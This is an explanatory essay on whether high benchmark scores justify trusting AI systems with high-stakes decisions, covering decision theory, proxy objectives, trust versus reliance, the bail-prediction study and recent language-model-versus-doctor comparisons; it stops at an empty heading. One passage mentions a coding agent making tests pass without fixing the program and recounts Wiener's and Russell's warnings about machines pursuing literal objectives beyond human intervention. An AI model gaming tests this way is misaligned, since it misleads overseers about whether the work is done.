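# Trusting AI systems with high-stakes decisions

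## The question and the argument to be tested

AI systems now score higher than professionals on some tests of medical, legal and other judgment. Trusting such a system with a high-stakes decision means letting its output settle a matter in which a mistake would cause harm that is severe or hard to undo. The central question is to what extent a high test score justifies that trust. Relevant research comes from statistical decision theory, machine learning, the philosophy of trust, and decades of work on how pilots and plant operators use automation.

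### The parts of a decision

An eighty-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after a fall. She has no fracture and her vital signs are normal, but her results don't settle whether the physician should admit her or send her home. *Revisits, Readmission, and Mortality From Emergency Department Admissions for Older Adults* (Zayas-Caban, 2025) places patients like her in a grey area, where neither objective findings nor local standards of care make the need for admission clear, and where admission rates vary widely between physicians and between hospitals. Older patients run a high risk of getting worse after discharge. In hospital they risk infection, delirium, faster cognitive decline and loss of strength from days in bed. Either mistake can do severe harm, and a patient who loses her independence may not get it back, so the decision is high-stakes even though it is routine.

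It has four parts: the options, a prediction of what each option would lead to, the value placed on those results, and the choice. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, write the same structure in the notation of economics. A decision-maker picks an action x from a set X. The payoff u(x, θ) depends on the action and on θ, a state of the world that nobody yet knows for certain (here, whether the fall had a serious hidden cause). A prediction is a signal s that turns the initial odds on θ into better-informed odds, F(θ | s). The best choice is then the action with the highest expected payoff:

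max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Agrawal and his co-authors reserve the word "judgment" for the effort of working out the payoff function u, which textbooks usually take as given. One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. The bank would approve a transaction it knew to be honest and refuse one it knew to be fraudulent. When it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. In their radiology example, an imaging system might give a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To decide whether to do a biopsy, someone still has to work out what doing one and doing nothing are each worth in each of those three states.

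The economists assume that only people can do this work. That was easier to assume in 2019 than now, when anyone can ask a language model what a patient in a given position would probably want. The distinction does not depend on the assumption, because a forecast does not include the payoffs, whether a person or a machine supplies them.

The difference between a prediction and a decision matters when reading test results, because many tests grade only the prediction. According to *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), a well-posed decision problem needs an uncertain state, a signal that carries information about it, a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule that grades the chosen action against the actual state. If the task is to give the probability that a patient will return to hospital, the "action" is a belief, and the scoring rule grades that belief.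 Admitting the patient is a different action and needs a different scoring rule. A system could get the top score on the forecasting task even if no one had defined the admission task.

Decision theory is also limited to the list of possible states it starts from. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the theory assumes the decision-maker does not contemplate any others. If the woman fell because someone at home pushed her, and nobody listed that possibility, neither the prediction nor the table of payoffs includes it.

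### Stated and intended objectives

A machine needs a definite objective, whereas an experienced physician can leave most of her payoffs unspoken. The machine's *stated objective* is the measure or instruction it is given to satisfy or maximise. The *intended objective* is what the people setting the task want the decision to achieve, whether or not they have put it into words. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that the purpose put into a machine had better be the one people really desire.

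The stated objective can differ from the intended one because it uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective. Hospitals commonly judge emergency care by how many patients return to the department and how many are readmitted to a ward. Zayas-Caban advises caution in reading either figure alone, because the same admission decision can improve one and worsen the other. The stated objective can also leave something out, which is called an *omitted payoff*. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) consider judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. A judge may also care about racial inequity, or about violent crime more than other crime, and an algorithm that predicts a single variable leaves those concerns out.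 Sometimes nobody can describe the objective well enough to code it, and this is exactly where *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an earlier paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, places human judgment.

Some notation makes the cost of a mismatch precise. Let S(a) be the score of action a on the stated objective and V(a) its value on the intended one, both averaged over what might happen given the information at hand. Write a_S for the action that maximises S and a_V for the action that maximises V. The loss from a wrong objective is

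L = V(a_V) − V(a_S)

L is never negative, and it is zero whenever the highest-scoring action is also best, or tied for best, under the intended objective. It has the same form as regret in statistics, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) defines as the best expected payoff attainable by someone who knew the true state, minus the expected payoff of the rule in use. That regret comes from ignorance about the world, whereas L comes from maximising the wrong thing and can be large even when the system has perfect information about the world.

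Here is how this works for the woman in the emergency department, using invented numbers. Let p be the probability that her fall had a serious hidden cause. Suppose a hospital stay does 1 unit of harm whatever the cause, and sending her home does 10 units of harm if there is a serious cause and none otherwise. Then V(admit) = −1 and V(discharge) = −10p, so admission is better once p exceeds 10%. Now suppose the hospital gives a system a stated objective that counts only missed illness. Admission scores 0 and discharge scores −10p, so the system recommends admission for every patient with any risk. If the woman's risk is 4%, discharge is worth −0.4 and admission −1, so L is 0.6. For a patient whose risk is 30%, admission is better under both objectives, so L is zero.

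A more accurate estimate of p would not reduce the 0.6, because the system in the example already has the risk exactly right. A trial on very sick patients would not reveal the fault either, because the defective objective and the intended one give the same answer for these patients.

### Capability, trust and reliance

*In-principle capability* is what a system can achieve under favourable conditions, for example on its best attempt or on average in a test. *Reliability* is consistent, robust and predictable performance in use, with limits on how bad the failures are. A system that gets 95 of 100 test cases right has shown capability. Its reliability depends partly on whether the other five errors are harmless or fatal, and whether anyone could have predicted them.

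"Trust" has several meanings in ordinary speech. The most useful distinction, between trust and reliance, comes from the engineering literature on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a physician may follow a system she distrusts because hospital policy leaves her little choice.

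*Trustworthiness* is a property of the thing trusted, and philosophers mostly set a higher standard for it than engineers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a trustworthy person is competent and willing to do what others trust them to do, and many philosophers add that the willingness must come from the right motive, such as goodwill. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the reaction to failure: an alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner, whereas a friend who lets someone down betrays them. Other philosophers hold that trusting someone is just seeing a low risk in relying on them, though critics reply that this erases the distinction. This simpler account is enough here, because a hospital can decide who or what should make admission decisions without settling whether a machine could betray anybody. Philosophers' point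 that trust usually has three parts (A trusts B *to do X*) still applies, since a system may deserve trust for one task and not for another.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call the X a contract and insist that it be explicit. They define a model as trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. This definition is too weak for high-stakes decisions unless the contract itself covers reliability, because a model can be capable of maintaining a contract and still sometimes break it. They give a stronger account of warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. If a physician trusts a diagnostic tool because of its polished interface, her trust is unwarranted even if the tool happens to be good. To check whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring her trust, secretly making the tool worse or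 better, and measuring again. If her trust doesn't change, something other than the tool's trustworthiness caused it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also defines reliance formally. It counts only the cases in which the person and the system recommend different things, because when they agree, nobody can tell whom the decision-maker followed. If a physician and a system disagree about 20 patients in 100 and she goes with the system on 15 of them, her reliance level is 75%. Researchers have usually called reliance appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but nobody knows at the time which advice is correct. Guo and colleagues instead compare the physician with an ideal reasoner who sees the same patient and the same two recommendations. If the ideal reasoner would side with the system on 12 of the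 20, the physician over-relies on it. Even if she sided with the system exactly 12 times, she could still do so for the wrong patients.

They measure both errors in lost payoff. A raw count of wrongly accepted advice would not show that it hardly matters which recommendation she follows when the two are about equally good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that researchers have studied measures of trust and of reliance, but that appropriate reliance remains underexplored.

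People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *Delegation* goes further than case-by-case reliance, because the system's output settles the decision and no person decides the case afresh. People's willingness to delegate is weak evidence that they should. In the economic model of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, people hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

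### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case for trusting an AI system with a high-stakes decision runs as follows.

1. The system scores higher than people on a stated measure.
2. The measure captures what the decision is for.
3. The system's failures are rare, foreseeable and limited enough for the stakes.
4. Test results hold for the cases the system meets in use.
5. The people and institutions around the system turn its performance into better outcomes.

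Conclusion: people should trust the system with the decision.

Someone can accept each premise and still reject the next. A geriatrician might agree that a system is better than her colleagues at keeping patients from being readmitted within thirty days, but deny that this measure captures the purpose of admission, because it leaves out delirium. Someone who accepts the measure may still object to the system's failures, since a better average can include a few catastrophic errors that no physician would have made. Failures that were rare and mild in testing may be common and severe in a hospital whose patients are older and sicker than those in the test. And a system that performs just as well in its new hospital may still leave patients no better off if physicians overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

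The word "foreseeable" matters in the third premise. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that does no better than chance on a two-way choice but whose errors follow a known pattern. A credit-scoring model, for example, might be more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. A loan officer who knows the pattern can use the model where it works and ignore it elsewhere. She can't do this with a more accurate model whose errors nobody can anticipate.

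According to the same paper, test data can support trust only if the data are accurate and representative, the world has not changed much since they were collected, and the metric represents the contract. The condition on the metric restates the second premise, and the conditions on the data belong to the fourth. None of these conditions limits how bad a failure may be or covers what physicians do with the output, so the argument needs separate premises for both.

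Doubts about the premises also add up. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, is only 59% sure that all five hold (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). There may be other grounds for trusting the system, so the remaining 41% is not the probability that the system is unsafe or that the conclusion is false. Most headlines are about the first premise, but strong evidence for it cannot make up for weak evidence for a later one.

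Besides its five premises, the argument assumes that only outcomes matter, because it moves from better outcomes to a claim about what people should do. A defendant might claim that he is owed a hearing before a human judge, whatever the error rates. A defender of the argument can reply that this claim belongs in V, along with everything else people want from the decision. If it does, the second premise becomes much harder to satisfy, because no measure of crime or missed court dates records whether a person decided the case.

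## What it takes to show that a system decides better than people

The first premise, that a system scores higher than people on a stated measure, has the longest record of evidence. Psychologists were already comparing experts with formulas in the 1940s, when the formulas were sums a clerk could do by hand. Most of the problems they ran into have recurred in studies of language models.

### Experts against formulas

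Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the early comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert studies a person's file, perhaps interviews them, and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, someone enters the facts into a formula or table based on earlier cases, which always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly they were judged, covering outcomes such as success in training, parole violation and recovery from psychosis. The two methods did equally well in about half of the studies, the formula did better in the rest, and no sound study clearly favored the clinicians.

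In one of these studies, Theodore Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict the grades of first-year students. The counsellors had interviewed the students and had their personality and interest test results, as well as their high-school rank and aptitude score. Sarbin's formula used only the rank and the score, and the counsellors' predictions were no better than the formula's.

Nearly half a century later, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage over more experienced clinicians, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material. An average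 advantage of 10% is modest, and in a large share of the studies the two methods were about equally accurate. But a formula costs almost nothing to run, which is a reason to use one even when it is only as accurate as a clinician.

Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formulas need not even be good ones. A linear model multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight and adds up the results. A "proper" model takes its weights from a statistical fit to past outcomes, usually a regression. An "improper" one gets them another way, such as by weighting everything equally or by using weights of random size with the correct sign, positive or negative. Dawes also included models of the judges themselves, fitted to predict a judge's answers rather than the actual outcomes. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions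 and the outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

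Regression was easily the best method on the first task, which had data on 861 patients. The student samples had only about 100 people each, and equal weights did better there because regression weights estimated from so few cases are imprecise.

The oddest column is the second. A model that only imitates a judge, and knows nothing about outcomes, predicted them better than the judge did. The usual explanation is that people weigh the same evidence differently from one case to the next. Suppose a judge's rating J consists of a steady policy M plus an error e, which has nothing to do with the evidence or with the outcome Y. Then

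corr(J, Y) = corr(M, Y) × √( var(M) / (var(M) + var(e)) )

If the error (e) varies as much as the policy (M) does, the square root of the policy's share of the variance is 0.71, and a judge whose policy alone would achieve a correlation of 0.50 achieves 0.35. The Illinois judges come close to this. Their correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.50 for the models of them, which keep the policy and remove the error.

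Expertise still matters. Dawes thought that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find, and one of his examples was a study of Hodgkin's disease by Hillel Einhorn. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn put them into a regression.

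An expert can also have a good reason to depart from a formula. In Meehl's standard example, a formula may correctly predict every week that a certain man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Whether a formula beats an expert therefore depends on how often the expert's departures from it reflect something real rather than noise, and researchers have to find this out separately for each kind of decision.

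Each formula also has to be compared with people separately. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to assess more than a million defendants, calculates its risk scores from over 130 undisclosed variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The same review describes a method for predicting missed court dates that selects a few variables and rounds their weights. It gives up precision to predict better, as Dawes's equal weights did.

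### The bail study and the missing outcomes

Judges deciding on bail see the defendant in person, so they have plenty of opportunity to notice important facts that are missing from the records. To find out whether they do, Kleinberg and colleagues used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The records included the information judges had on file, such as current and previous charges, and what defendants did after release. The researchers used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. The model estimated each defendant's probability of failing to appear in court, the only risk New York law lets judges consider at this stage. It did not use race as an input, and the researchers tested it on cases they had kept out of the training data.

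Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% committed other new crimes, so the judges do not seem to have picked out the safe ones.

This check works only for defendants whom a judge released. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if they had been released. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where outcome data exist only for cases in which an earlier decision allowed the outcome to be observed. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the recorded outcome as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the outcome of interest and Z is 1 if it was observed and 0 if not. Banks have the same gap in their records because they learn about repayment only from people to whom they lent money.

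A hypothetical example shows how large this error can be. Suppose 100 defendants have similar files. A judge releases 60, and 12 of them (20%) miss court. A model trained on the released defendants assigns everyone in the group a 20% risk, so it predicts 8 missed court dates if the other 40 are released too. But the judge may have jailed those 40 because of something unrecorded that she noticed in the courtroom. If their real risk is 50%, releasing them would lead to 20 missed dates. Without any assumption about the jailed defendants, we can say only that releasing all 100 would lead to between 12 and 52 missed dates.

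Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, and after the researchers accounted for borough, courthouse, weekday and year, lenient and strict judges appeared to see similar defendants. The researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency and began with the defendants released by the most lenient group, whose behavior after release is on record. They then simulated jailing some of these defendants, starting with those the model ranked riskiest, and subtracted the court dates those defendants had missed. They could compare the result with what stricter judges achieved by choosing for themselves which additional defendants to jail.

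Compared with the most lenient group, the stricter judges jailed a further 13.0% of defendants and reduced crime by 18.7%. ("Crime" in the New York results means failing to appear in court.) If they had followed the model's ranking and jailed the riskiest defendants first, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only a further 6.3%, or reduced crime by 32.9% with the same amount of jailing. The stricter judges did not jail defendants in that order. The second most lenient group could have done all its extra jailing among the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only a third of the additional people it jailed were in that 12.0%.

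The comparison between lenient and strict judges is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done, but it applies only to jailing more people than the most lenient judges do. The better-known estimates come from a simulation in which the model's ranking decides every case: 24.8% less crime with the same number of people in jail, or 42.0% fewer people in jail with the same amount of crime. The simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers filled in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar files. This is the step that goes wrong for the 40 defendants above. The researchers report that the gains remain under fairly extreme assumptions about information available to judges but not to the model, and that a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants shows a similar pattern. The estimates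 still depend, however, on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated the old experiment of modelling the judge. They trained a second algorithm to predict which defendants judges would release, and a rule that released people in order of that predicted likelihood did much better than the real judges. If judges had departed from their usual practice because of useful private knowledge, the rule should have done worse than they did. The researchers conclude that whatever moved the judges in those cases, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, was mostly noise.

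### Different skill or different preferences

Some of these gains might have nothing to do with accuracy. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) list the bail study among comparisons that they think need more careful reading. Their argument uses the true positive rate, the share of real cases that a decision-maker catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that they flag. A doctor who flags more patients raises both rates. A model can be set to any level of caution, and its results across those levels form the ROC curve. Researchers usually plot doctors' average rates as a single point and conclude that the model is better if the point falls below the curve.

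Averaging doctors' results can make a model look better than doctors who are just as skilled. Suppose, to take an artificially simple case, that a model that flags a fraction f of healthy patients catches √f of the sick ones. Two doctors perform exactly on the model's curve but disagree about how bad a false alarm is. One flags 4% of healthy patients and catches 20% of sick ones, while the other flags 64% and catches 80%. If they see equal numbers of patients, together they flag 34% of the healthy and catch 50% of the sick. At the same false positive rate, the model catches 58%. It appears eight percentage points better because the curve bends, so the average of two points on it falls below it.

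Real doctors do disagree this much. Feng and colleagues studied a free health check in China for couples planning a pregnancy, in which doctors judged whether the pregnancy was at risk of an abnormal outcome. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, some flagged nearly everyone and others hardly anyone. Their false positive rates averaged 23.6%, with a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points.

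Their second objection is that nobody can measure a single doctor's skill precisely. The median doctor in their data had made only about 400 diagnoses. If, for illustration, one pregnancy in 20 had gone wrong, those diagnoses would include 20 real cases. An observed true positive rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so a doctor who looks worse than the model may just have been unlucky.

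Feng and colleagues therefore compared the model with each doctor separately and allowed for this uncertainty. Their model was not impressive. Given one pregnancy that went wrong and one that did not, it would rank the first as riskier only about 68% of the time. It still outperformed 46.1% of the doctors at a 95% level of confidence. When they replaced those doctors with the model and kept the others, the true positive rate rose by 46.6% and the false positive rate fell by 10.1%. The model replaced 51.2% of the doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals. So the model still has an advantage despite the objection, but the data support that claim only for particular doctors, who were fewer than half of the total.

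Differences in strictness between judges could inflate the bail study's simulated gains, and could also explain part of the success of the imitation judge, which applies one standard to everybody. They can't easily explain why stricter judges released high-risk defendants and jailed low-risk ones, because a judge who only wanted to be stricter would jail the next-riskiest defendants. Preferences could explain this only if judges weigh the same risk differently for different defendants, perhaps because one defendant has children at home. Feng and colleagues assume in their own model that judges don't do this. If judges do, their choices reflect a payoff that the study omitted, not poor prediction.

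### Language models against doctors

The bail model and the Chinese model each did one narrow job. A language model can read a medical record as it stands and propose a diagnosis for almost any patient, so researchers can now compare it with doctors across much of medicine. The largest set of such comparisons is in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). Most of its experiments tested OpenAI's o1-preview on written cases. The doctors' scores came mostly from earlier studies.

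On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. The cases were published, so the model might have seen some of them in training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before the end of its training data and 73.5% on later ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for doctors using conventional resources. A rubric that gives points for each item an answer mentions can favour longer answers, and *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* disputes that the 55-point gap can be attributed cleanly to the model's superiority.

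Other results were less one-sided. On six diagnostic cases never made public, the model scored 97% and doctors using conventional resources scored 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few cases. The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which do serious harm if overlooked. This result probably matters most for high-stakes decisions, and it is based on only 18 cases.

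The experiment closest to practice used 76 real patients, chosen at random, from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. o1, the successor to o1-preview, and two attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) read the records and proposed diagnoses at three stages: on arrival, after the emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians graded the proposals without being told who had written them, and could hardly ever tell. On arrival, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. On admission, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the doctors.

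On arrival, o1 was ahead of one doctor by 9 patients out of 76 and ahead of the other by 13. On admission, it was ahead of the better doctor by only 2 patients, while that doctor was ahead of her colleague by 7. o1's lead was statistically significant only at the first two stages. With only two doctors in the comparison, the experiment can show that o1 did better than these two, but not how it would rank among emergency physicians in Boston, let alone elsewhere.

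In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that has a language model play a panel of five doctors who argue about which question to ask or test to order next. The system has to gather its own evidence, which is more like a doctor's work than reading a finished case. In the simulation, described in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the doctor or system first gets a short summary of one of 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the complete file and reveals findings only on request. If the file doesn't contain a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because answering "not available" would reveal that the test was irrelevant. A third language model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

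The researchers had physicians check these stand-ins. Physicians flagged eight of the 508 gatekeeper replies they reviewed as potentially problematic, and when physicians graded a sample of diagnoses themselves, they mostly agreed with the automatic judge. But the simulation has no patient who forgets a symptom or describes it badly.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that, in the published study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases, while generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 cases reconstructed from emergency department records, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal cases with just a short prompt.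 Adding the simulated panel raised that score by about four percentage points but did not significantly improve results on the emergency cases.

In dermatology, the most experienced doctors are still ahead of AI, at least on one measure. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports on a study in *JAMA Dermatology* by Julien Anriot and colleagues, who tested 652 physicians and several models on 1,117 cases, deliberately including rare and difficult lesions and photographs of uneven quality. Physicians assigned each lesion to one of nine categories. Those with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) were right 74.2% of the time, and those with less than a year were right 59.1% of the time. PanDerm, a model trained on a broad range of skin images, scored 72.2%. A version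 that also received ordinary photographs and the patient's details scored only 66.3%, so the extra information did not help it, just as extra information had not helped Sarbin's counsellors.

The same model did much better than the physicians when the task was only to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of lesion, was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians as a whole. It correctly identified 94% of benign lesions, compared with 65% for physicians. But if the model's 0.82 and 94% come from the same setting, it caught only about 70% of the cancers, fewer than the expert dermatologists did. That difference would matter to a patient deciding whom to consult, and neither the nine-category score nor the balanced accuracy shows it.

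All these models were out of date by the time the results appeared. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the *Science* paper, date o1-preview to September 2024 and o1 to December 2024, so the models were 19 and almost 17 months old when the *Science* paper was published. PanDerm's developers first described it in late 2024. The 83.2% for MAI-DxO appears to belong to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, though the researchers also tested GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Newer models are not better at everything. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5 got nearly 87% of the journal cases right with the simulated panel but 72% without it, fewer than the older GPT-5. If current models do better on the emergency and dermatology tasks, though, the emergency results are an underestimate and the expert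 dermatologists may have lost their lead.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

The humans in a comparison should be the people who would otherwise make the decision. Specialists or whole teams usually handle cases as difficult as those in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the MAI-DxO study compared the system with generalists working alone. That is a reasonable test for a clinic that has no specialist to call, but the wrong one for a teaching hospital. On the nine-category task in the dermatology study, the winner depended on whether the model was compared with beginners or experts, so a hospital would have to know which its patients would otherwise see.

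Tools and information can matter as much as skill. In the preprint on MAI-DxO, doctors who were told not to look anything up got 20% of the journal cases right. In the published study, doctors could consult reference materials and got 36.1%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the second figure is the fairer one because doctors at work can always look things up. In the Boston experiment, the two physicians had only the written record, though doctors normally also rely on how distressed a patient looks or sounds. In the bail study, by contrast, the judges had all the information the model had and could also see the defendant, which makes the model's success more impressive.

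The choice of cases also affects the comparison. The Boston patients were a random sample, so the result is evidence about that department's ordinary work. Journals choose puzzling cases, and a doctor who has learned to suspect common illnesses first will do badly on a set with most of those illnesses removed. The length of the record may matter too. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the *Science* study, acknowledges in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* that the model would probably have done worse with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

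The hardest thing to get right is which outcome to measure. In all three medical comparisons of 2026, success meant naming the correct diagnosis, but an old woman who has fallen may need a bed whether or not anyone can name the cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release saying that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", because the model's task was to offer a second opinion, not to manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues make the same point about their own work, noting that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

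Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which follow patients from the moment of the decision. Microsoft plans a study at the same Boston hospital in which consenting patients will receive the usual care while MAI-DxO produces its own recommendations, which researchers will compare with the doctors' decisions. The study will replace the simulated patients with real ones, but it will still have the problem of selective labels. If the doctor sends the woman home and the system would have admitted her, the hospital will learn how she did at home but not how she would have done on the ward. To learn whose recommendations are better, researchers would have to choose at random, for some patients, whether the hospital follows the doctor or the system.

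## The right answer to the question asked, and the wrong one for its purpose

A trial that chose at random between the doctor's recommendation and the system's would still need somebody to decide which outcomes to count. The second premise is about that choice. Even a high score on a measure is no evidence that the measure captures the purpose of the decision.

### Maximising the wrong thing well

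Consider two actions, a and b, that the stated and intended objectives rank in opposite orders, so that S(a) > S(b) but V(a) < V(b). A system that maximises S perfectly always chooses a. A clumsier system, which picks b by mistake with probability e, achieves on average

(1 − e) V(a) + e V(b)

and this rises as e rises. If these are the only two actions, every improvement in the system's skill makes the result worse by the intended objective.

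In the emergency department example, which uses invented numbers, the hospital's stated objective counted only missed illness. A system that applies it flawlessly admits every woman with a 4% risk and scores −1 for each on the hospital's real objective, where discharge would score −0.4. A system that misapplies the stated objective three times in ten does better, averaging −0.82. For patients with a 30% risk, both objectives favour admission, and the same error rate lowers the average from −1 to −1.6. The flawless system therefore does more good overall unless low-risk patients outnumber high-risk ones by more than ten to three.

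Skill still has value when the objective is wrong, but even if a system maximises S perfectly, some loss may remain that only a change to S can remove. The same loss appears when a health system ranks patients by cost instead of need, or when a coding agent makes its tests pass without fixing the program.

In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener warned about machines that learn to play games. He imagined a country using one to plan a war. If the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine could win by those rules while sacrificing everything the country cared about, even the country's own survival. He worried most about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he compared them to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and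 receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. Wiener thought this kind of magic gives people what they literally asked for rather than what they meant.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned the warning into a criticism of his own field. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he describes a "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. He thinks this design gets more dangerous as machines get more capable, because people rarely manage to write down everything they care about. Russell would instead have machines aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. That uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

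### Wrong predictions and misread questions

A bad recommendation does not show which fault produced it. Suppose a system recommends sending the woman home, and two days later she dies of a slow bleed. The system may have predicted wrongly, putting her risk at 4% when the evidence supported 30%. It may have misread the question, taking "home" to include a nursing home with night staff when the physician meant the flat where she lives alone. Or it may have had the risk and the options right and recommended discharge because its stated objective was to free beds.

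Kops and Tsakas (2026) model misreading mathematically in *Choice via AI*. A person offers the system a menu M of options. The system replaces it with its own interpretation, I(M), and recommends the option in I(M) that it ranks highest. In their example, someone asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization from the economics literature, and the system, which understands "economics" too broadly, recommends one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*. They require only that the interpretation preserve basic implications, meaning that adding options to M never removes any from I(M).

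A system can have the right values and still fail in this way. Suppose a patient prefers treatment A to B and B to C, and the system ranks them in the same order but reads A as B, B as C and C as A. Offered A and B, it considers B and C and recommends B. An observer would wrongly conclude that it ranks B above A. Offered B and C, it recommends A, which isn't available. Kops and Tsakas use a case like this to show that a system's choices can be orderly even when they aren't among the options offered. In such a case, an observer can discover the misreading by offering the system one option at a time.

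A system's recommendations can provably be consistent with a person's preferences even when the system ranks the options differently. Consistent recommendations are therefore limited evidence that the system shares the person's objective.

These faults need different repairs. More data or a better algorithm can correct a wrong prediction, and clearer wording can correct a misreading, but neither changes the system's goal.

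### What the purpose includes

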